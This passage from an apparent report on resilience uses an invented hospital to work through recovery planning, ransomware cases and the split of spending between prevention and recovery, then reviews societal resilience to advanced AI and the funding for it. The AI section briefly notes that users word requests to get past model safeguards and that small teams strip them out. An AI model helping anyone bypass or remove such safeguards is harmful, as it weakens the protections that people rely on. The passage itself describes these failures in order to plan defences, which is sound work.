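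Loading data is the predictable part of recovery. SIFMA's *Principles for Data Recovery From a Severe Cyber Scenario* (2023), from an American trade association for the securities industry, separates steps that firms can rehearse and speed up, such as rebuilding a blank machine, from steps that depend on the incident, such as finding and removing the malware. A timed rehearsal at the hospital therefore shows only the minimum time that recovery would take.

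Attackers entered the network of Ireland's public health service in March 2021 and set off ransomware eight weeks later. The service switched off its computers nationwide, and within a week the attackers handed over the decryption key without payment. Even with the key, the service needed until September to decrypt all its servers and restore nearly all its applications. The accountancy firm PwC, which reviewed the attack, found that the service had copied its backups to offline tape only periodically, so it is unclear how much data the service would have lost without the key.

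Firms can also keep a third site, designed so that an attacker is very unlikely to get into both it and the main systems. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication* (2025) reports that many firms are testing a switch to one, but that the practices it describes come mainly from large, complex firms. The hospital couldn't afford a third site, but it could print every current patient's drug chart each evening. This would cover the most urgent need using a few hundred sheets of paper.

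### Restart order and authority to shut down

Some systems depend on others, so engineers have to restart them in the right order. If the records service needs the login service, and the login service needs the network's address book, the address book has to come first. Dependencies can also be circular. When Facebook's network went down for about six hours in October 2021, the tools engineers needed to repair it ran on that same network, so the company had to send people to the data centres.

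A written plan often misses dependencies between systems. The FCA's *Cyber Coordination Group insights 2025*, which collects lessons from financial firms, reports that tests on live systems and realistic replicas revealed firewall dependencies that firms might otherwise have found only in a real incident. The plan must also remain available during an attack, and Digital Watch's *UK government urges firms to keep paper backups for cyberattack recovery* reports that the NCSC advises firms to keep their contingency plans on paper.

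Before anyone can restore a system, somebody may have to switch it off to stop the damage spreading. The hospital should give that authority to a person who is present at three in the morning. Suppose a shutdown costs 0.3 function-days and would save 3 function-days if the attack is real. If $p$ is the chance that it is real, shutting down is worthwhile when

$$3p > 0.3$$

so the night manager should act on a 10 per cent suspicion. At that level, nine shutdowns in ten would be false alarms. A manager who expects a reprimand for the first false alarm will wait for more evidence, so the board has to state in writing that it accepts them.

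Shutdowns can be very disruptive. In May 2021, staff at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, found a ransom note and stopped the pipeline within about an hour. It stayed shut for five days, and many petrol stations ran dry. The attackers had hit the company's business computers, and investigators found no sign that they had reached the pipeline's controls. Staff couldn't have known that at the time, and stopping was probably the right decision. But a better barrier between the business and control networks, and a faster way to confirm that it had held, might have shortened the closure considerably.

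### Faster attackers

In May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the UK Treasury warned that the most capable AI models could already hack better than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They asked firms to fix flaws sooner and consider automated defences. For recovery, they referred firms to the existing October 2025 practices. That is reasonable, because a clean rebuild works the same way whether a person or a machine did the damage. But faster attackers are more likely to reach the backups before anyone notices, which makes offline backups more valuable.

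In November 2026, the authorities published further practices, which are not binding, on AI and cyber risk. According to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026), attackers with advanced AI may exploit a flaw within hours or days, where they once needed weeks or months. The authorities therefore want firms to look for weaknesses continuously instead of at intervals, starting with internet-facing systems. They encourage automatic fixes where feasible, particularly hot patching, which installs a fix without interrupting the service.

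A faulty automatic fix can stop every machine at once, as CrowdStrike's update did in July 2024. The hospital could install each fix on one of its three login servers and wait two hours before doing the other two. Those two would stay exposed for two extra hours, which adds little risk if attackers need a week to exploit a new flaw, but much more if they need an hour. The May statement called for firms to speed up "while mitigating the operational risks from doing so", which leaves each firm to choose the delay.

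The authorities also cautioned firms about using AI for defence. Advanced systems can give different answers when they assess the same network twice, so firms have to check the results. Human oversight must be "capable of changing outcomes". An engineer who approves 400 fixes an hour does not provide that oversight, even though the hospital's records would show a human signature on each fix.

Good recovery doesn't help with every loss. Seers (2026) mentions in *UK finance sector cyber incidents hit second-highest level in five years* that hackers took about €100 million from the French lender Crédit Mutuel Arkéa and $6.3 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Restoring computers doesn't bring back stolen money or undo the copying of patients' records. To protect against theft, the hospital has to rely on controls that keep intruders out or limit what any one account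 can reach.

UK authorities will soon have some evidence about how firms would cope. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 resilience test. The Bank is also preparing an exercise in which financial authorities coordinate their response to several cyber incidents at once.

### Learning from incidents and improvising

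Adapting starts with a review of what happened. A review takes little more than staff time, but it often fails because the reviewers stop when they find a person to blame. If the hospital's reviewers conclude that a ransomware attack happened because a clerk opened an attachment, the remedy is a training course. If they also ask why one attachment could reach the records service, they may find the contractor's connection. A review achieves nothing if nobody carries out its recommendations, so the hospital should check after six months how many it has completed.

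Design changes put the lessons of an event into practice, as FLEX did after Fukushima. But an organisation may prepare only for a repeat of the last event. Raising a sea wall to the height of the 2011 tsunami would have been a narrower response than preparing to lose all power for any reason.

No design covers everything, and Hollnagel and Woods are mainly interested in how people deal with what it misses. Hollnagel says a resilient organisation must be able to respond to events, monitor what is changing, learn from experience and anticipate what may come. He argues that safety specialists focus too much on accidents and not enough on ordinary work, which usually goes well because people constantly adjust to shortages and surprises. At the hospital, nurses may already keep a whiteboard of drug times for days when the records service is slow, and an analyst who asked them about it could build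 on that practice.

Woods calls the central ability "graceful extensibility", a system's capacity to stretch when events go beyond what its designers allowed for. In his account, systems without it tend to be brittle at their limits, even if they work very well within them. He and Matthieu Branlat describe three common ways adapting goes wrong: people use up their reserves faster than the problem grows, different groups work against each other, or everyone keeps using a method that no longer fits.

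Workers at the Fukushima Daini plant, a few miles south of Daiichi, improvised successfully after the tsunami disabled cooling at three of its four reactors. One power line from outside still worked, and they laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand in roughly a day to bring power to the pumps. All the reactors reached a safe shutdown. Staff at Bellevue Hospital also improvised during Hurricane Sandy, when they helped carry fuel up 13 flights of stairs to the generators. This kept the power on long enough for the hospital to evacuate its patients in an orderly way.

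Such stories are weaker evidence than they appear. Workers at Daiichi improvised too, wiring car batteries to dead instruments and pumping in water from fire engines. But they had lost nearly all their power, and an explosion at one reactor damaged the cables and hoses they were laying for others. Much of the difference between the two plants was due to the power line that survived at Daini. At Three Mile Island the operators also adapted to what they saw, and their decision to cut back the emergency cooling led to the meltdown.

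Hollnagel accepts that success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments. That makes the theory hard to test, because investigators usually learn whether an adjustment was good only from its result. The cases do suggest that improvising depends heavily on materials and accurate information. Spending on spare cable, standard hose couplings and instruments with their own batteries may therefore help staff improvise as much as training does.

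The hospital can test that ability cheaply during its next drill with paper records. Without warning, the organisers could remove something the plan depends on, such as the box of forms or the one nurse who knows the restart order, and time how long the emergency department takes to find another way.

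## Dividing money between prevention and resilience

The hypothetical hospital has to divide its money between prevention, such as its message filter and login checks, and resilience, such as its offline copies, spare servers and drills. The best split depends on prices, how well the hospital knows its threats, and whether it could repair the harm.

### Anticipation and resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for relying more on recovery. Days after the accident at Three Mile Island, he contrasted anticipation, which removes dangers before they do harm, with resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur (*Trial Without Error*, 1979). He wanted planners to balance the two by guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous threats and dealing with the others as they came.

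Wildavsky reasoned that people can imagine endless dangers, but only a few ever happen. Guarding against all of them raises costs until small organisations can no longer compete, leaving a few large ones that respond to trouble in the same way. Precautions also use up resources that people would need to deal with the unexpected. He expected fewer accidents but a much greater chance that any surprise would become a catastrophe. For energy, he recommended keeping a variety of sources, including solar and nuclear power, so that the country could cope whatever happened to one of them.

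Nine years later, Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) developed this into a theory of how societies become safer. The sociologist James Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, explains that the choice between anticipation and resilience depends on whether people can predict a change and whether they know what to do about it. Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when both are true. Otherwise he wanted more resilience, because precautions may do more harm than good and may deprive people of the benefits of whatever they prevent.

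At the hospital, power failures meet both conditions because they recur and a generator deals with them, while attack methods that have not yet been invented meet neither. The contractor's remote connection met neither until the analysts found it. It now meets both, so by Wildavsky's rule the hospital should repair it.

Short criticizes Wildavsky for counting total benefits and harms while paying little attention to who receives them. People who suffer from someone else's trial and error may get little of the gain. Wildavsky also argued that because society gets safer despite constant new hazards, the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. In reply, Short argues that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, and that governments improved public health partly by monitoring it, which is a form of anticipation. This reply is persuasive because we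 can't tell from a general rise in safety whether trial and error or monitoring produced it.

Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010) write in *The Rise of Resilience* that Wildavsky's book earned much praise but "never inspired much empirical work". The rule therefore rests mainly on reasoning and on examples that Wildavsky chose himself.

### The proposal to move money to recovery

Linkov and Kott suggest that organisations accept the current level of cyber risk and spend money on resilience instead of more protection. They argue that each further reduction in risk costs more than the last, and that expensive protection plans often wait for funding while systems remain unprepared.

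The proposal applies to systems that have already completed their cost-effective risk reduction. This condition is easy to overlook, but an organisation that moves money out of prevention before making a cheap repair gives up the best use of that money. The condition is also hard to check, because whether a repair is cost-effective depends on how much each incident costs, which depends on how quickly the organisation recovers.

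### A cost comparison for the hospital

Suppose the hospital starts with no offline copies and no paper forms, so it loses ten function-days in each successful attack on the records service. The analysts estimate 0.22 successful attacks a year. The board now values a function-day at $2 million, up from £100,000 earlier, because the new figure includes harm to patients as well as the hospital's own losses. Both values are invented.

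Let $\lambda$ be the number of successful attacks a year, $D$ the function-days lost each time and $v$ the value of a function-day. The expected loss a year is

$$E = v\,\lambda\,D$$

which gives $2 million × 0.22 × 10 = $4.4 million. Offline copies, staged restoration and practised paper forms reduce $D$ from 10 to 1.5, and so reduce the expected loss to $0.66 million, a saving of $3.74 million. Two possible controls reduce $\lambda$ instead. By the earlier estimates, a fourth control that misses the contractor's connection reduces it only to 0.20, and closing half of that shared route reduces it to 0.12.

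| Purchase | Saving a year, bought alone | Saving a year, with faster recovery already in place |
|---|---|---|
| Faster recovery | $3.74 million | |
| Fourth control | $0.36 million | $0.05 million |
| Closing half of the shared route | $2.0 million | $0.3 million |

Each control loses 85 per cent of its value once the hospital recovers faster, because each attack it stops would have cost 1.5 function-days instead of ten. Likewise, if the hospital closes half of the shared route first, faster recovery saves about $2.0 million a year instead of $3.74 million. Buying both saves $4.04 million, less than the $5.74 million total of the two separate savings. Two teams that each justify a budget from their own figures will therefore overstate what they achieve together.

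The decision also depends on what each measure costs. Closing half of the route costs £60,000 (about $80,000) a year. Suppose faster recovery costs $1.5 million a year. The hospital should then buy both, since each saves more than it costs even after the other is in place. If closing half of the route cost $500,000, it would be worthwhile only for a hospital that recovered slowly. The fourth control is worth at most $50,000 a year once the hospital recovers faster, so the board can reasonably refuse it. Linkov and Kott's proposal therefore works for the fourth control but not for the contractor's connection.

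So far, the calculation covers only attacks that the analysts listed. Let $u$ be the number of times a year that an unforeseen cause stops the service in the same way:

$$E = v\,(\lambda + u)\,D$$

With $u$ at 0.1, a little below the analysts' earlier estimate for unlisted causes, faster recovery saves another 0.1 × 8.5 × $2 million = $1.7 million a year, for a total of $5.44 million. The fourth control and the repair to the contractor's connection save the same amounts as before, because neither addresses unlisted causes. This calculation supports Wildavsky's preference for resilience when prediction is poor.

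The board doesn't need a precise value for $u$. Faster recovery saves $17 million per outage, so a plan costing $1.5 million a year pays for itself if outages from all causes come more often than about once in eleven years. The estimated rate of outages from attacks ranged from 0.02 to 1.2 a year, and at the bottom of that range the plan would save only $0.34 million a year. Adding $u$ raises the savings to $2.04 million, which is more than the plan costs.

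The plan might fail, for example if attackers reach the offline copies. At 0.22 attacks a year, and ignoring unforeseen causes, it would still pay for itself if it worked in 40 per cent of attacks. The calculation assumes that a ten-day closure is ten times as bad as a one-day closure. A long closure is probably worse than that, because nearby hospitals can take the patients for only about a day, which would make recovery worth more.

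Multiplying frequency by damage also explains why spreading money between prevention and resilience tends to work. Halving the number of attacks reduces $E$ as much as halving the damage from each, and each further halving of either usually costs more than the last. *Defence in depth against human extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion about extinction risks. It divides defences into prevention, response and resilience, and finds that investing significantly in all three is usually best. As long as unforeseen causes are few, the hospital should spend its next dollar on whichever measure cuts its factor by the larger percentage.

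### Harm that recovery can't undo

The comparison so far excludes stolen records. Suppose the hospital holds records on 400,000 patients, attackers copy all of them in each successful attack, and the board values the harm at $100 a patient, or $40 million an attack. The expected loss from theft is then 0.22 × $40 million = $8.8 million a year, which faster recovery would not reduce.

The comparison now reverses. Closing half of the shared route saves $6.0 million a year if bought alone, which is more than faster recovery saves even with the unforeseen cause included. It still saves $4.3 million a year when faster recovery is already in place, up from $0.3 million in the earlier comparison.

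The hospital can also reduce the harm by keeping fewer records on its network. If half of the records belong to patients who haven't visited for ten years, and the law allows it, the hospital could delete them or move them to storage with no network connection. This would save $4.4 million a year on the same assumptions, and it would also work against a thief who used a method that no one had listed. Prevention doesn't always require naming the threat, and limiting what a system exposes is the closest thing to a defence against irreversible harm from any threat.

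Criminals have adapted to the difference between the two kinds of harm. Tom Meurs and his colleagues studied 481 ransomware attacks, using data from the Dutch police and a firm that helps victims respond. They jointly modelled whether victims paid and how much, according to the University of Twente's *UT maps decision-making processes of victims of ransomware*. GÉANT's *University of Twente Maps Decision-Making Process for Ransomware Victims* reports that victims with recoverable backups were 27.4 times less likely to pay. Data theft raised the sum paid by a factor of 5.5.

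Help Net Security's *What makes ransomware victims less likely to pay up?* reports that victims paid in 40 per cent of cases with data theft and 25 per cent of those without. GÉANT reports that theft had no effect on how often victims paid, probably because Meurs's model also accounts for other differences between victims. Either way, stolen data gives criminals something to sell back even when the victim can rebuild every computer. The figures cover only victims who went to the police or called in the firm, and organisations with good backups may have been better run in other ways.

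Legal duties may also remain after the data is restored. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) quotes the reasoning applied under US health-privacy rules that an attacker who encrypts patient records has acquired them, which makes the attack a breach. An American hospital could restore all its records within a day and still have to treat the attack as a breach.

Wildavsky's rule depends on how well people can predict a danger and respond to it, so it doesn't cover irreversible harm very well. The hospital can't predict a particular theft, so the rule would favor resilience, but resilience can't help the patients whose records are gone. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Short thought this exception too small, and gave the example of damage to the biosphere, which may be approaching a threshold beyond which it can't recover. Baum's cases of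 overwhelmingly powerful opponents also involve harm beyond recovery. Linkov and Kott accept that some damage is beyond recovery, so their proposal to move money applies only to harm short of that point.

### Whether resilience encourages risk-taking

IRGC (2018), the resource guide of the International Risk Governance Center, includes several other versions of Baum's worry about moral hazard, that people who expect to recover may take more risks. Colanda Cato and colleagues at a US Army research institute warn that resilient units may become overconfident and take on more than they can handle. Superiors, who do not bear the risk themselves, may also give such units longer deployments or more dangerous postings because they cope well.

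The hospital example has a milder version of the same effect. After the hospital buys faster recovery, closing half of the contractor's route is worth $0.3 million a year instead of $2.0 million, so a sensible board will pay less for it. This is reasonable if the only harm is lost service, because an attack now costs $3 million instead of $20 million. Attacks would have to rise from 0.22 to about 1.5 a year to leave the hospital worse off than it was at the start.

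The answer changes if attackers also steal records. An attack then costs $60 million before the hospital buys faster recovery and $43 million after, so a rise of only 40 per cent in successful attacks, to about 0.31 a year, would cancel the whole benefit. Patients would also bear most of the harm from theft, which a board would miss if it looked only at function-days.

Seat belts are a resilience measure, since they limit the harm from a crash without preventing it, and there is better data on them than on most such measures. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, enough to offset the lives saved. If he was right, seat-belt laws should raise deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, who get no protection from the belt. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested this in 2003 by comparing American states before and after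 they introduced such laws. The study found that deaths among people in cars fell, with no significant rise in deaths among others. A crash is still frightening and painful with a belt on, which may be why drivers changed their behavior so little.

Insurance is different because it moves the cost to someone else. In the Dutch data, insured victims paid ransoms 2.8 times as large as uninsured victims did, though they paid no more often. TechRadar's *Ransomware operators are demanding more if they detect cyber-insurance* reports that attackers search a victim's network for the policy soon after breaking in, and raise their demand if they find one. This is a change in the attackers' behaviour, and the figures don't show that insured organisations were more careless.

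Christopher Barrett and Joanna Upton, economists at Cornell University, draw on their work on poverty in the IRGC guide to argue that the danger of moral hazard is fairly small as long as resilience means an acceptable standard of living, because people who want better lives and fear losses will keep avoiding risks. Very poor households may even invest more of their own money once they know that a drought won't ruin them. This argument suits farmers who bear their own losses, but it is weaker for a bank that expects a government rescue or a hospital board whose patients bear the harm.

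Prevention has the same problem, since people built more houses behind the levees in New Orleans. The objection is therefore a reason to look at who bears the remaining harm, but not a general reason to prefer prevention. The hospital should keep its limit on successful attacks alongside any limit on lost function-days, so that it still notices a growing number of break-ins when restarts get faster.

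### Returns on resilience spending

Norström, Queiroz and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience Science Must-Knows*, state that the return on resilience investment "far exceeds its initial cost", counting avoided losses, economic growth, and social and environmental benefits. They concede that researchers have measured these gains poorly and that policymakers lack robust figures. This weakens their claim considerably, because nobody can know that a return is large without measuring it.

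Better measurements exist for disasters. The US National Institute of Building Sciences, a non-profit, reported in 2019 that federal grants for reducing disaster damage saved about $6 for every $1 spent. Its analysts estimated what floods, storms, earthquakes and fires would do to the same properties with and without the work, put a money value on deaths, injuries, repairs and lost business, and converted future savings to present value.

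The choice of discount rate has a large effect on the result. The institute discounted future savings at about 2 per cent a year and, for buildings, counted them for 75 years. A project that saves $1 every year for 75 years is worth about $37 today at a rate of 2.2 per cent, but only about $14 at 7 per cent. For such a project, a return of 6 to 1 at the lower rate becomes 2.3 to 1 at the higher one, which is still enough to make it worth doing.

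In 2009, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster damage in American counties with earlier government spending on preparedness, and estimated that $1 of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Because this method uses records of what happened instead of a simulation, it captures effects that an engineering model might miss. But counties that spend more on preparing may differ in other ways that also reduce damage, and the comparison can't account for every such difference.

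An average return is also a poor guide to what the next dollar will return. *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (Toplu-Tutay, Hasenbein and colleagues, 2026) models 3,752 hospitals and nursing homes in Texas, 122 of which flood in at least one of its tropical-cyclone scenarios. In the model, a planner spends a fixed budget on floodwalls before knowing where the flood will come, then pays for evacuation, repairs and lost business. The table shows the results for plans that minimise cost. The loss with no walls and the last column are calculated from the paper's figures.

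| Budget for floodwalls | Expected loss per cyclone flood | Loss avoided per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | About $1,000 million | |
| $50 million | $555 million | About $9 |
| $300 million | $202 million | $1.40 |
| $600 million | $10 million | $0.64 |

Toplu-Tutay and colleagues report that the investment pays for itself within a single comparable flood at every budget. This is true of each budget as a whole, but the last $300 million avoids only $192 million of loss per flood, so it would take about one and a half floods to pay back. The number of years depends on how often such floods occur, which the calculation leaves out.

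They also found that, with $50 million to spend, planning for average flood depths instead of the whole range of scenarios would raise expected losses by $210 million. Plans that minimised only financial losses tended to give less protection to facilities in poorer and otherwise vulnerable areas. At the $300 million budget, the planner could cut a disruption index weighted towards those areas by 20 per cent for a 4.6 per cent rise in expected cost.

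The Texas model assumes that repairs always take the same time for a given depth of water, about 53 days per foot at a hospital. The planner can't buy a faster recovery, so the results compare prevention with waiting, not with resilience. Most of the national figures also leave out resilience, because the federal grants paid largely for work such as buying out flood-prone houses and strengthening buildings, which this report counts as prevention even though its supporters call it resilience. Good evidence of a 6 to 1 return on floodwalls would not be evidence of any return on drills.

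Models that let planners fund both prevention and resilience tend to produce plans that mix the two. *Two-stage Robust Optimization Approach for Enhanced Community Resilience Under Tornado Hazards* (2023) looked for the best plan against the worst-case tornado and found that strengthening buildings and paying for recovery together worked better than strengthening alone. This surprised the researchers, because recovery costs much more per building. The plan concentrated the money in the densely populated centre of the city. The researchers suspect this pattern would change if the population were more evenly spread.

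This work doesn't give a single ratio for dividing money between prevention and recovery. *A General Multicriteria Optimization Perspective on Resilience* (2026) reports that different kinds of preparation improve different measures of resilience, and that the rate at which planners can trade one measure for another varies by case. *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (2025) applied an allocation model to emergency management in Iowa and concluded that better data on how much each project achieves would improve the allocation. The invented hospital also needs better data, because its $3.74 million depends on a drop from ten function-days to 1.5 that only drills and restoration tests can confirm.

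Even when investing in recovery is worthwhile, the people who could do so may have little incentive. *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026) reports that energy markets often invest too little in resilience because cautious investors can't fully trade away the risk of losing money. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) finds that off-site backups cost a fraction of a typical ransom. But victims who pay usually get their files back, so paying can seem like an acceptable plan, even though each payment funds attacks on others. The paper therefore recommends that governments offer financial incentives for backups. Governments have incentive problems too. Healy and Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness.

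## Resilience to risks from advanced AI

Companies that build advanced AI mostly try to limit its risks by changing or restricting the model. They test it for dangerous abilities, train it to refuse harmful requests, filter conversations and decide who may use it. Since about 2024, some researchers, governments and funders have argued that society also has to prepare for these controls to fail, and they have borrowed the word "resilience" for that work. There is much less evidence behind it than behind resilience to floods or bank outages, and most of the people who would have to prepare don't build the models.

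### Why safeguards on the model leave risk behind

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect controls on AI models to become less effective as more organisations learn to build advanced ones, an argument that later work builds on. The computing power to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to one estimate, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

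Safeguards on a particular model can also fail. Users find ways to word requests that get past them, small teams with a copy of the model can remove them cheaply, and attackers can steal the model. Some developers deliberately leave safeguards out, as the French company Mistral did when it released models without them so that users could develop their own moderation. Safeguards block useful work too, since a model that won't discuss viruses is less help to a vaccine researcher.

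Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, add another reason in *Position*. Much of what an AI system can do now depends on choices made after training, such as how much computing power a user devotes to each answer and which tools the model can operate. DeepSeek-V3.2, a free Chinese model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. No developer can try every such combination before release, and a good set of tools spreads freely once people know how to build it.

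Suppose a hospital faces 20 attacks a year, ten of which depend on an AI model. If one developer makes its safeguards perfect, but eight of those ten attackers can switch to another company's model, the safeguards prevent two attacks and may slow down the other eight. Goemans and colleagues expect controls on models to stay important for years and want other measures to complement them.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

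Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Controls on the model act on the first two links. Adaptation, as they define it, takes those two as given and acts on the last three. Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions from coping with a warmer climate, and the OECD estimates that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to coping.

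At the hypothetical hospital, an attacker might use AI to imitate the voice of one of the contractor's engineers and ask the help desk for a new password.

| Type of intervention | Purpose | Example at the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make the harmful use harder or more costly | The contractor takes its engineers' names off its website |
| Defence | Stop the use from causing the initial harm | The help desk calls the engineer back on a number it already has |
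| Remedy | Limit the impact after the initial harm | Emergency care moves to paper forms while engineers restore the offline copies |

The hospital doesn't need to know which company's model the attacker used for any of these to work.

To adapt, society has to repeat three steps: identify and assess the risks that AI creates or worsens, find and evaluate possible responses, and carry out the chosen ones and measure the results. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating these steps. This definition is closest to the adaptation phase of the National Research Council's four phases, while absorbing and recovering from a shock fall mainly under remedy.

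The cycle has often been slow. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Developers can give people more time by releasing a model in stages, but the gain may be small. If free models match a restricted one after eight months, a hospital that sets its budget once a year gets at most one chance to budget for a response. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that some harms may be irreversible, and repeating the cycle would not repair those. They offer the framework to help people think of measures, and don't claim that the measures in their examples would work.

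### Resist, absorb, recover, adapt

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, sorts resilience measures into four functions.

| Function | Example for biological attacks | Example for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Resist: make a shock less likely or less severe | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Require a second proof of identity at login |
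| Absorb: keep critical functions going | Trace contacts and quarantine them | Divide networks so that staff can isolate infected parts |
| Recover: restore normal service | Stockpile vaccines and antibiotics | Restore systems from offline backups |
| Adapt: reduce vulnerability to later shocks | Strengthen international biosecurity rules | Give organisations incentives to report incidents |

The first row is largely prevention, so a government could follow this scheme and put most of its resilience budget into keeping attackers out without getting better at restoring services.

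Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence about how well such measures work against harm from AI, and the examples in their table come from threats that did not involve it. This older evidence applies best to measures whose effectiveness doesn't depend on how skilled the attacker is. Engineers restore offline backups the same way whoever wrote the malware, so the Dutch data on ransomware victims are still relevant. But training staff to spot clumsy scam emails may be useless against fluent ones, and somebody could engineer a microbe to resist the antibiotics in the stockpile.

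AI can also strengthen defences. Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that looks for software flaws, reportedly helped stop attackers from exploiting one in 2025. But attackers can use such tools to find flaws too. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

Sectors also depend on each other. After Hurricane Sandy, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. A hospital that prepares well for an AI-assisted attack may still lose services because its water company did not prepare.

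### Assessing a country's capacity

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to assess how prepared a country is. It uses three categories of indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for things that can't be measured directly.

Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm. For cyberattacks, assessors might record how heavily the country relies on digital services and how many serious attacks it suffers. For chemical and biological attacks, they might record the population's health and whether extremist groups are active. Coping capacity covers what people can use straight after a shock, such as emergency services, medical stockpiles and teams that respond to computer break-ins. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, including training future security specialists.

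Assessors can draw on statistics, questionnaires or expert judgement, and express the results as scores or labels such as "high readiness". The categories of vulnerability and coping overlap, since a country's ordinary hospital capacity counts under vulnerability and its emergency medical services under coping. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society did not respond at all, much as inherent risk is the risk before controls, but decided this would be too hard to measure.

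The framework has been tried on Australia, without an attempt at an overall score. Nobody has defined how much resilience is enough, and no other country had results to compare. Many of the sources were international rankings, which show whether Australia does better than Canada but not whether either is ready. The trial did identify particular gaps, including in medical stockpiles and in checks on people who buy chemical and biological materials.

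For biological threats, they drew on separate indicators from the Global Health Security Index. This is safer than relying on its overall scores, which were a poor guide to COVID-19 deaths, because an individual indicator, such as a record of what is in a stockpile, can still be useful. Some of their other suggestions are weaker. For example, they suggest estimating how many security professionals a country has from the number of people there who use GitHub, the code-hosting site, but that number also includes hobbyists and web designers.

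### A trial on Microsoft's public documents

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (August 2026), Simons, Saeri and colleagues adapted the framework to assess how a company that supplies AI agents (systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks) affects everyone else's ability to cope when those agents fail. They defined 16 indicators, searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords, and kept the 142 passages that matched an indicator.

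The documents were strongest on measures that fit Microsoft's product strategy, such as giving each agent a verifiable identity, testing what agents can do, and supplying security software. They were weaker on commitments that could cost the company money or limit its freedom, including fixed limits on dangerous capabilities, emergency shutdown, compensation for people whom agents harm, and public reporting of incidents. Microsoft also promotes increasingly independent "digital workers", which increases society's exposure to risk. Many of the riskiest uses trigger an internal review rather than a ban.

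These results are based on what Microsoft publishes, and the company may do things it doesn't disclose or fail to do things it describes. Simons and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also found that the documents covered adaptive capacity most, but this is partly because half of their indicators measure it.

Counting passages can mislead too. The indicator for risk thresholds had the most matching passages, 25, yet Simons and colleagues found that a model in Microsoft's highest risk tier would face further review but not a ban on release. Their account of shutdown is inconsistent, because the text says that the documents didn't discuss rapid intervention, while their table lists automatic containment of security incidents and checks that stop an agent's risky actions. A more careful criticism of the documents is that Simons and colleagues found no commitment in them to shut agents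 down in an emergency.

Simons and colleagues leave it to later research to test whether other readers would classify the passages the same way and whether companies with better coverage have fewer or milder incidents. Until someone tests the link to incidents, the framework is a reasonable list of questions to ask a company, but no one knows whether companies with good profiles have safer agents.

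### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

The largest announced funding comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* compares AI with fire and electricity, which became safe enough for daily use after societies added hydrants, building codes, circuit breakers and testing laboratories. The Foundation's programme starts with biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. By the usual definitions, work on model safety is prevention rather than resilience. The Foundation's cyber-resilience work will concentrate on important organisations that can't afford strong defences, which would include the invented hospital.

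According to a footnote to Zaremba's article, the Foundation's $25 billion commitment covers both AI resilience and a programme on life sciences and curing disease, over an unspecified number of "years ahead". The Foundation hasn't said how it will divide the money. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, wrongly reports that the whole $25 billion is for societal resilience.

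The grants announced so far give a rough idea of how much of the $25 billion might go to resilience. Zaremba writes that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million for AI resilience and had announced $100 million for life sciences in April. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million for scientific datasets. Resilience therefore accounts for about $130 million of $355 million, or 37 per cent. If that share held, it would receive about $9 billion, but three announcements are a weak basis for a forecast. The $130 million is about half of one per cent of the $25 billion.

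The UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting societal systems total up to £4 million, which is small beside the industry's spending. Bengio and colleagues cite pledges of $500 billion over four years for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project.

Other commitments are largely access to the companies' own products. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announces $1 billion from the company, separate from the Foundation, in subsidised cyber-defence models, training, support and partnerships for essential services. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government is putting in £100 million and the two companies are contributing up to £200 million in credits and model access. That access may be very useful, but the companies set the price of what they give, so the figures aren't directly comparable with cash.

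### Defences against any pathogen

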